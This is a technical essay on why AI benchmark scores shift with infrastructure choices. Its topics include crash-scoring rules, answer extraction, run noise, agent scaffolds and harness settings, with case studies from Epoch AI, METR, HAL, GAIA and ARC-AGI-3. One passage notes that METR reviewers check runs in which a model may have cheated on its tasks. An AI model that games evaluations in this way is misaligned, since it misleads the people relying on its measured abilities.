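The infrastructure needs a rule for scoring tasks that ended in a technical error. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 34 and loses 6 to crashes. The score is 60% if the evaluator counts crashes as failures and 63.8% (60 of 94) if the evaluator leaves them out. Leaving them out is fairer if crashes happen at random. But if most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, as in Anthropic's experiment with the strict memory limit, 60% is closer to the truth. A revision that switches rules would change the score by almost 4 points.

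Rerunning the crashed tasks avoids this choice when the fault is temporary. Epoch AI does this for its published results and, except in unusual cases, reports a score only once no errors remain. When it compared hosts, however, it retried each question up to three times and counted it as failed if the error persisted. The choice of host therefore probably affects Epoch's published scores less than that test suggests.

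The last step is to extract the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI's program looks for the word "Answer" followed by a letter and gives no points for anything else. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, yet Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%. If Yi-34B-Chat was right at least 25% of the time when the program could extract its answer, the program must have failed to extract an answer at least 40% of the time.

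A program that tolerates format errors would raise the scores of models that make them and leave other models' scores unchanged. Since these models tend to be older and weaker, the trend would become flatter. Tasks with tools have a similar problem. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that some models often could not call the tools in Epoch's earlier set-up, and each such failure made the model fail the task.

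### Random noise and systematic shifts

Repeated runs of the same set-up give different scores. Averaging them reduces this noise but doesn't remove a *systematic shift*, which affects every run in the same direction. For example, averaging a hundred runs on the host that never received GPT-OSS's reasoning setting would only have measured the wrong set-up more precisely.

Random variation between runs can be large enough to hide a real shift. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks with three models and two scaffolds. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting.

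Suppose that new infrastructure raises a model's true score by 2 points and that single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An evaluator who runs the model equally often on the old and the new infrastructure would get these margins:

| Runs on each infrastructure | Systematic shift | 95% margin of error for the measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | ±4.2 points |
| 4 | 2 points | ±2.1 points |
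| 16 | 2 points | ±1.0 point |

With one run on each infrastructure, the evaluator could easily measure no change or a change of 5 points. Running the benchmark 16 times on each makes the shift clear but doesn't remove the difference between the new scores and the old ones.

Scores on the same tasks can clearly differ for reasons that remain unknown. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a reported score of 65% on GPQA-Diamond, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Noise between runs probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Epoch attributes it to differences in settings but can't tell which ones, because people who publish scores often don't report the prompt and temperature.

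The same influence can add random noise to scores or shift them systematically, depending on when the runs take place. If an evaluator spreads runs over many hours and days, as Anthropic recommends, slow periods mostly average out. If all the old runs took place on a quiet weekend and all the new ones on a busy Monday, the comparison also includes the difference in speed.

Reproducing a known result can reveal shifts in scores caused by a broken set-up. CAIS found and fixed several faults in the software it used for SWE-Bench Pro, then checked its set-up by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. But matching the reported scores for one family of models doesn't guarantee a match for others, which may have trouble with different tools or hosts.

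### Epoch's bundled upgrade

On 12 February 2026, Epoch upgraded its SWE-bench Verified evaluation to version 2.0.0, changing the scaffold, the containers and the token limits. Any of the three could have contributed to the higher scores. The new scaffold offers tools modelled on those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which other developers have widely adopted, so models probably fail fewer tool calls. The old tools clearly caused trouble for some models. Brand and Denain report that DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with them, whereas DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with another scaffold. The new token limits are also far above the 300,000 that Epoch once used, although its change log does not list the limit that applied just before the upgrade.

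The scaffold, containers and limits all changed in version 2.0.0, so the old and new scores alone can't show how much each change contributed. Three changes allow eight combinations of old and new parts, and comparing version 2.0.0 with its predecessor covers only two, all old and all new. Any split of the total change in score among the three would fit those two results equally well.

Even testing every combination of changes might not settle how much each one contributed to the new score. Suppose a model scores 60% with an old scaffold and old token limits. The new scaffold alone raises the score to 64%. The new limits alone have no effect, because failed tool calls end most runs before the model runs out of tokens. Together, the two changes raise the score to 70%. If the evaluator changes the scaffold first, it seems to contribute 4 points and the limits 6, but if the limits change first,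 the scaffold seems to contribute all 10. The extra 6 points come from the combination, so assigning them to either change is arbitrary.

The split would probably also vary between models. A model that had struggled with the old tools could gain a lot from the scaffold, while one that worked well but slowly could gain more from the limits. A correction estimated on the first model would then be wrong for the second, so an evaluator can't add the same number of points to every old score. Epoch AI avoids this problem by re-testing key models and hiding older results, but its default graph leaves out any model it did not re-test.

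Epoch's change log does not list old and new scores for individual models. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) contains some results from the old procedure, since it used Epoch's 2025 runs on 95 of the 500 tasks. METR found that pass rates on these tasks were close to those on the full set.

| Model | Tasks passed in the old set-up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 30 of 95 (32%) |
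| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 of 95 (54%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 of 95 (63%) |
| GPT-5 | 61 of 95 (64%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 of 95 (66%) |

Subtracting these percentages from the version 2.0.0 scores would give only a rough estimate of the upgrade's effect. The percentages are based on 95 tasks, so a single task changes a score by more than one percentage point, and the version 2.0.0 scores are based on a different set of 484 tasks. A proper comparison would run each version several times on the same tasks.

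The upgrade also affects research that builds on the old runs. METR asked maintainers of the software projects to review the passing solutions, which were produced with the old scaffold and limits, and concluded that the maintainers would reject about half. The same models might write better or worse code in the new set-up, and METR thinks better prompting and elicitation could resolve many of the remaining problems.

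## How much of a score comes from the agent scaffold?

Epoch AI's bundled upgrade can't show how much a scaffold alone affects scores. Other evaluators have tested this by giving the same model the same tasks in different scaffolds. Their results range from no detectable difference to a gap of 28 percentage points.

### What scaffolds do at each step

Agent scaffolds run the model in a loop but differ in how much happens before each action. METR uses two general designs, ReAct and Triframe, for most of its time-horizon measurements. In February 2026, it compared them with two commercial coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests a fifth design, planner-then-executor.

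| Scaffold | What happens at each step |
|---|---|
| ReAct | The model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next one. |
| Triframe | An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions and several raters compare them. The scaffold carries out only the top-rated action. |
| Planner-then-executor | The model first writes a complete plan without using tools. A fresh conversation then receives the plan and carries it out with tools. |
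| Codex | The model works in a simple loop as in ReAct, but with a more advanced tool for editing files. |
| Claude Code | The main agent works in a simple loop, but it can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. |

The advisor, actors and raters in Triframe are all the same model with different prompts, so one action takes several calls to the model. Codex and Claude Code give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each developer has also optimised its scaffold for its own models.

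Scaffolds also differ in how much text they send and what they do when a conversation gets too long. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, sends 800. Claude Code shortens a long conversation automatically, whereas mini-SWE-agent stops when the conversation exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once.

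### Uniform effects and interactions

A new scaffold may help every model equally, or it may help some and hurt others. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the two with a simple sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + variation between runs

The model effect is how far a model's average score across all scaffolds lies from the overall average. The scaffold effect is how far a scaffold's average score across all models lies from the overall average. The *interaction* is how far a model's score in a particular scaffold differs from what these two effects predict. In the following invented example, scaffold 2 adds 6 points on average in both cases.

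| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2, uniform effect | Scaffold 2, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 56% | 60% |
| Model B | 56% | 62% | 58% |

If scaffold 2 raises both models' scores equally, B keeps its 6-point lead. With the interaction, A gains 10 points and B only 2, so A moves ahead. The average of the four scores in that case is 56, A's model effect is −1 and the effect of scaffold 2 is +3. These add up to 58, and the other 2 points of A's score of 60 are the interaction.

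In a small experiment, noise can easily look like an interaction between model and scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests of three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, which suggests a uniform effect. But GPT-4o's standing against the other two varied by scaffold. It tied with Claude Haiku in one, tied with the better Claude Sonnet in another, and came last in ReAct. When the researchers reran Sonnet with nothing changed, however, its score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks. The largest gap between scaffolds for any model was only four tasks.

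### The GAIA experiment

Starace ran a much larger experiment on GAIA, a benchmark that tests general-purpose assistants with questions that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace tested five models in ReAct, planner-then-executor and a third scaffold, Planner-Actor-Rater, in which a planner suggests the next steps, an actor carries them out and a rater either accepts the answer or asks for more work. Starace modelled this third scaffold loosely on Triframe, whose raters judge proposed actions rather than answers.

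Each model was given three attempts in each scaffold at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Most of the others failed because Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that Anthropic's published software did not recognise. The table gives the share of correct answers on Level 2, with failed runs counted as wrong. The figures in brackets exclude the runs that failed because of this error.

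| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% (84%) | 66% (82%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% (74%) | 60% (71%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% (51%) | 22% (24%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct in the headline result, which leaves out runs that failed because of an error by Anthropic. The gap is only 14 points if those runs count as wrong. Neither figure is clearly right. The error ended 43 of the 258 Opus runs with Planner-Actor-Rater and none with ReAct, so counting them as wrong lowers the scaffold's score for a fault that wasn't its own. Leaving them out probably makes the scaffold look too good, because the error occurred after the software had removed earlier web addresses to shorten a long conversation,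 and a long conversation suggests a harder question. If half of the 43 runs had succeeded, the gap would be 22 points.

The choice also affects the ranking. With ReAct, Opus is third, 20 points behind GPT-5.5. With Planner-Actor-Rater, it's first if the faulty runs are left out and third if they count as wrong. But Starace found that scaffold effects differed between models under either rule (p < 0.0001).

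It is hard to say what caused the gap for Opus, because ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two scaffolds had, and it had no text editor. Some or all of its deficit may come from these differences in tools. Starace therefore considers the comparison between the other two scaffolds cleaner, and Opus shows no significant difference between them. The scaffold's effect still depends on the model, however. Haiku did 20 points better in Planner-Actor-Rater than in planner-then-executor, while Gemini did 11 points worse, and both differences are statistically significant.

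The other weakness is that Starace turned off the models' reasoning to save money, although the preregistered plan had it on. A model that reasons before it acts can plan for itself, so a separate planner may add less. Liu and Han's results suggest that this setting matters. When they turned off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on 45 hard programming tasks, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source programming scaffold. With only 45 tasks, the rises could easily be due to chance.

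Starace had also predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty runs left out, this was true of the Claude models on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) allows comparisons across more kinds of tasks. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) introduced it with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in areas including programming, science, web navigation and customer service. HAL usually runs a model both in a specialist scaffold for the benchmark and in HAL's own generalist scaffold, where the model takes every action by writing Python code.

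In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's results for 18 models to compare how much scaffolds and models affect scores. They converted each score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which makes a step from 94% to 95% count for more than one from 50% to 51%. They fitted a regression that predicts the log-odds from the logarithm of the cost and a separate constant for each benchmark. This explained about half of the variation in scores (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding a constant for each scaffold improved the prediction more than adding one for each model, so they concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation than models do.

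That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, partly because the comparison favors the scaffolds. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their constants only have to fit the results there. A model's constant has to fit its results on every benchmark, even if the model is good at programming and poor at browsing. The regression also controls for cost, so it measures value for money rather than the best score a model can reach. And it has no term for interactions, although Gundlach and colleagues found interactions in about half of the comparisons they plotted.

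Their comparison of rankings shows the interactions more directly. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialist scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one helped some models and hurt others. The two GAIA rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A randomly chosen pair of models therefore had about a 58% chance of being in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance.

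Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger set of HAL results with a statistical model that does include interactions. They estimated how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1, with this formula:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *R*/(*t* × *s*))

Here *M* is the variance between models, *T* the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, *S* the variance from interactions between models and scaffolds, and *R* the remaining variance. The benchmark has *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. The formula has no term for a scaffold effect that is the same for every model, because such an effect doesn't change the ranking.

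If *M* = 1, *T* = 1, *S* = 0.5 and *R* = 3.3, the reliability with 50 tasks and one scaffold is 0.63. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because adding tasks does not reduce *S*/*s*. Running the original 50 tasks in a second scaffold as well would raise it to 0.77.

HAL's benchmarks have the same limit. Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models, and found that adding unlimited tasks would raise them by at most 0.10. For ranking particular combinations of model and scaffold, reliability is between 0.94 and 0.99. A buyer can therefore use HAL to find the best combination for a benchmark much more reliably than a forecaster can use it to find the best model.

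They also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the models. The agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks models to reproduce scientific results. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58. For CORE-Bench Hard, Gundlach and colleagues found a negative correlation between the rankings in two of the scaffolds, CORE-Agent and Claude Code. The two findings probably differ because HAL's Claude Code results on this benchmark cover only Claude models, and a few similar models can easily change places in a ranking.

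*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the difference between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the difference between the best and worst scaffold. The analysis estimated one average effect for each scaffold, so the ratio can't show how much scaffolds matter to individual models. For example, a scaffold that raises one model's score by 10 points and lowers another's by 10 would have an average effect of zero across the two.

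### Programming benchmarks and METR's test

Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and it considers the effect especially large for weaker models. Older results varied even more between scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published SWE-bench scores from different scaffolds.

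| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points |

The scores come from different teams, and the last row combines two models, so the differences reflect more than the scaffold. Still, the scores suggest that good models can solve these short programming tasks in almost any reasonable scaffold. Brand and Denain reported an intermediate case in 2025, in which a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

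Some readers had doubted METR's time horizons because they expected Claude Code and Codex to do much better than METR's own scaffolds. METR tested this in February 2026 and found no such advantage. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its new task suite, using the same Inspect infrastructure, and compared the results with those it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

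METR compared the resulting time horizons by *bootstrapping*, which means recalculating them on many random samples of the existing results, where each sample can repeat some results and omit others. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if neither scaffold were better. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but not by enough to be statistically significant.

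METR also read the transcripts of tasks on which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds, looking for technical faults that might have held the products back. It found that the scoring had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. After METR corrected these scores, the products still had no clear advantage. Like other audits that start from failures, this check was more likely to raise scores than to lower them.

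A lack of tokens does not seem to explain the result either. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising near the original budget of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

The transcripts suggest some reasons why the products did not do better. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 noticed only at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People using these products often check and correct the agent's work, but in METR's tasks the agent works alone.

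### Why the results disagree

Low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real difference, explains part of the disagreement. METR's test can't rule out a moderate effect. If the bootstrap results roughly follow a normal distribution, Codex's 14.5% means that Triframe led by about 1.1 standard errors. A test like METR's has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors, more than two and a half times the measured lead.

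Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also reran models with nothing changed. In the median comparison, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. They calculated that an evaluator using 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between scaffolds only about half the time.

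They also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, where an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval of −0.9 to 1.2 points. This is better evidence than METR's that an elaborate product doesn't necessarily outscore a minimal scaffold, because the interval is narrow enough to rule out a large average effect.

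Too few tasks can also make scaffold effects look larger than they are. Many reports give the gap between the best and worst scaffold. This gap can't be negative, so random variation can make it positive even when the scaffolds are equally good. If results vary as much as they did in Liu and Han's reruns, the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds would differ by about 6 points on 45 tasks. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points. Only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

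The same problem affects Starace's smaller gaps. A gap between the best and worst scaffolds can't be negative, so its interval would nearly always exclude zero. Starace counts GPT-5.5's 6-point gap on Level 2 as borderline evidence for that reason alone. In direct comparisons, none of the three scaffolds was significantly better than another for GPT-5.5. The gap for Opus is too large to be due to chance, even at 14 points.

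Some large scaffold effects are real but limited to one model. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code asks the model to continue when a response reaches the limit, but OpenCode does not. Cut-off responses ended 34 of the model's runs in OpenCode, and all but one of those runs failed. A model that writes shorter responses would not have this problem.

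The scaffold's effect also depends on the type of task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the other 445. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed from benchmark to benchmark, although one scaffold was best for Kimi on all three. On investment-banking tasks, *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that three open-source scaffolds differed only modestly in score but greatly in running time.

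Task type could explain why the gap was larger on GAIA than on METR's suite. GAIA's questions depend on finding information online, so a good search tool can be decisive. Many programming tasks need little more than a command line, which even mini-SWE-agent provides. But task type can't explain why results differ so much within SWE-bench Verified.

The quality of the baseline scaffold probably explains more, because a product that adds little to a good scaffold can add a lot to a poor one. METR compared the products with a strong baseline for each model, using ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5 after preliminary results suggested that each model did better in that scaffold. Starace used the standard ReAct set-up for GAIA without changes, and Gundlach and colleagues compared specialist scaffolds with a single generalist one.

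Even the software that connects a scaffold to a benchmark can greatly affect the score. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal version of this software and 73.4% with the full version. A reader who saw only the first score might blame the scaffold for a problem in the connecting software.

Other differences between runs can be mistaken for scaffold effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, which seems to contradict METR's result for the same model. But budgets and network access also affect scores on that benchmark. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the original fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Without matched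 budgets and network access, the 9.5-point gap can't be attributed to Claude Code alone.

On this evidence, switching between well-built scaffolds usually changes a current model's score on programming tasks by less than 5 points. The effect can be several times larger if a scaffold lacks a tool the tasks require, mishandles a model's output or has a faulty connection to the benchmark. Evaluators can't tell from an average which models will be affected.

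### How a new scaffold bends a trend

Changing the scaffold partway through a series distorts the growth rate, even if the new scaffold raises every score by the same amount. Suppose the best models in four successive periods score 40, 50, 60 and 70, and a new scaffold would raise every score by 8 points.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Fitted rise per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
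| Old scaffold throughout | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| New scaffold from period 3 | 40 | 50 | 68 | 78 | 13.2 |
| New scaffold for all models | 48 | 58 | 68 | 78 | 10 |

The fitted rise is the slope of the ordinary least-squares line. For four equally spaced periods, the formula multiplies the scores by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, adds the results and divides by 5. The extra 8 points in periods 3 and 4 therefore add 8 × (0.5 + 1.5) / 5 = 3.2 to the slope. The trend overstates the rate of progress by almost a third, although the models improved by the same amount in every period.

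The error depends on when the scaffold changes and how long the series is. If the scaffold had changed in period 2 or period 4, the fitted rise would have been 12.4. A change in the middle of eight periods instead of four would add only 1.5 points to the slope. A short trend with a recent scaffold change is therefore especially unreliable, and forecasters often extrapolate from short, recent trends.

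The same calculation applies to time horizons, with growth measured in doublings instead of points. Suppose that the horizon doubles every six months across four models released six months apart, and that a new scaffold doubles the horizons of the last two. The fitted growth rises from 1 to 1.4 doublings per six months, and the doubling time falls from 6 to 4.3 months. METR's test found no sign of such a large gain from Claude Code or Codex, but a smaller gain would also shorten the fitted doubling time.

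A maintainer can subtract a uniform effect from the later scores, but this correction is unreliable if there is an interaction. Suppose the new scaffold adds 4 points in period 3 and 12 in period 4, still an average of 8. The fitted rise is then 14. Subtracting 8 from both scores lowers it to 10.8, which is closer to the true rise of 10 but still too high.

Retesting every model in the new scaffold removes the break but may change the growth rate. If the scaffold adds 12, 10, 6 and 4 points to the four models, their scores become 52, 60, 66 and 74, and the fitted rise drops from 10 to 7.2. Both figures come from using the same scaffold for all four models. They differ because the new scaffold makes up for some of the older models' weaknesses.

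The evidence on whether weaker models gain more is mixed. The published SWE-bench scores and Starace's Level 1 results for the Claude models suggest that they do, but the Level 2 results do not. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, reports the correlation between a model's average score and how much its results varied between scaffolds. It was −0.73 on one measure of success and +0.16 on another. A maintainer therefore can't assume that a new scaffold will flatten or steepen the trend without retesting both old and new models.

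## Should the scaffold stay fixed over the years?

A new scaffold can flatten or steepen the trend in scores, so a maintainer who tracks models over several years needs a policy on scaffolds. The maintainer can run every model in the same scaffold, give each model the best one available at the time, or do both and publish two scores. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best systems can do.

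### One scaffold for every model

If the scaffold never changes, better prompts or tools can't raise the scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a reasoning benchmark of small turn-based games that a model has to play without instructions. The foundation had another reason to exclude custom scaffolds from the official leaderboard. According to The Decoder, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a system for the task. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted scaffold scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

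The same scaffold doesn't suit every model equally well. Models from 2019 or 2020 continue text and weren't trained to return tool calls in the format a modern scaffold expects, so many of their failures would be formatting errors. Maintainers can make the format less strict. ARC Prize's software, for example, accepts the name of an action in ordinary text as well as in JSON.

A simple format doesn't help a new model that depends on features the scaffold lacks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to reason in private messages, which stay in the conversation from one step to the next. When a conversation gets too long, the system summarises it and continues. A scaffold that deletes these messages therefore puts the model in a situation it did not face in training.

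A fixed scaffold is thus likely to suit models from around the time it was designed better than much older or newer ones. If it lowers the score of only the newest of four models by 10 points, the fitted rise per period falls by 3 points (1.5 × 10 / 5, by the formula used earlier), and progress seems to slow down.

Even a standard scaffold may change. According to a repost of ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation reworded its default prompt to explicitly invite the model to carry information forward from one action to the next. The change could matter a great deal in a game that takes hundreds of moves, but measuring its effect would require rerunning earlier models.

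### The best scaffold for each model

People mostly use AI models in products that developers have adapted to them, and these products improve along with the models. A benchmark that keeps an old scaffold misses this improvement. Using the best scaffold for each model captures it, but the score then also depends on how hard the evaluator worked on the scaffold. A well-known model may come with a product that its developer has spent months optimising, while a model from a smaller company may get a default set-up and a few days of attention.

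Trying several scaffolds on the test itself also inflates the score. Suppose all the scaffolds are equally good and random variation gives each score a standard deviation of 3 points. An evaluator who tries two scaffolds and reports the higher score will overstate the model's performance by 1.7 points on average. The average error rises to 3.5 points with five scaffolds and 4.6 with ten. Adjusting prompts and tools after each attempt can inflate the score further, which is why Epoch AI warns against customising the scaffold for each model.

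METR avoids this problem by choosing the scaffold on a separate set of tasks. It first tries a new model on a small *development set*, where it picks a scaffold such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex and fixes failures that come from the set-up. It then runs the model on the larger *test set*, which takes about 1,000 runs. A scaffold that did well on the development set by luck has no advantage on the test set, so the choice doesn't inflate the final score. Afterwards, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, and reviewers examine runs in which it may have cheated. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

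With a small development set, an evaluator can easily choose the worse scaffold. Suppose two scaffolds have true success rates of 52.5% and 47.5%, and the evaluator runs each once on the same number of tasks, 20. If the results are independent, the better scaffold has only about a 64% chance of scoring higher, excluding ties. Choosing the worse one would make the model's score too low. METR's staff may also learn from one model's test runs and apply this when preparing the next, so the separation between development and testing probably becomes less strict over the years.

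METR's rule lets the scaffold change but keeps the procedure for choosing it constant. METR's trend therefore shows how well models do after a similar search for a suitable scaffold. Part of the increase in scores from one model to another could still come from better scaffolds.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and ARC Prize published the model's ARC-AGI-3 results the same day. In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the model receives a grid of coloured cells, chooses one action at a time and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on the levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores with two scaffolds on the Semi-Private set, whose games are not public.

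ARC Prize's *Standard harness* is a minimal scaffold that works the same way for every company's models. The model writes its own visible notes, which carry forward through the game. The *Provider Adapter harness* also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, this harness replaces earlier text with a shorter version, which is called *compaction*. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

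| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
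| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best from each scaffold and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between the scaffolds ranges from 36 points at max effort to more than 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 in the Provider Adapter harness, where the model is so close to a perfect score that more effort can hardly help. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so some small differences may be noise.

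Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible answer, which the scaffold can preserve. If so, the Standard harness partly measures how well a model performs after losing its hidden reasoning.

OpenAI had complained about this loss in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The official scaffold discarded the model's hidden reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction. Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI does not give a score for either change alone, so the contribution of each is unknown.

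The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a response from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He rejected scaffolds that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepted general settings that all users of a company's API can turn on. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter harness fits this rule because retained reasoning and compaction aren't specific to ARC-AGI-3.

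ARC Prize nonetheless treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure for comparing models from different companies, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the other figure, stating that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its results table puts this score next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's own scaffold with two changed settings, which the company says better match real-world performance.

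The settings are defensible, but the table applies them only to the new model. The score seems to rise by 92 points in eight weeks from Sol to Astra, but it rises by 55 points when both models use the Standard harness. The mixed comparison therefore makes the improvement look about two-thirds larger. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely and that TNW's own launch coverage repeated it without the caveat.

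Adjusting Sol's old score of 7.8% cannot correct the comparison, because the result depends on the method. Multiplying the score by Sol's gain on the public games gives about 22%, while adding the 37-point difference between Astra's two best scores gives 45%. Only running Sol on the Semi-Private games with the new settings would show which estimate is closer.

### Publishing both scores

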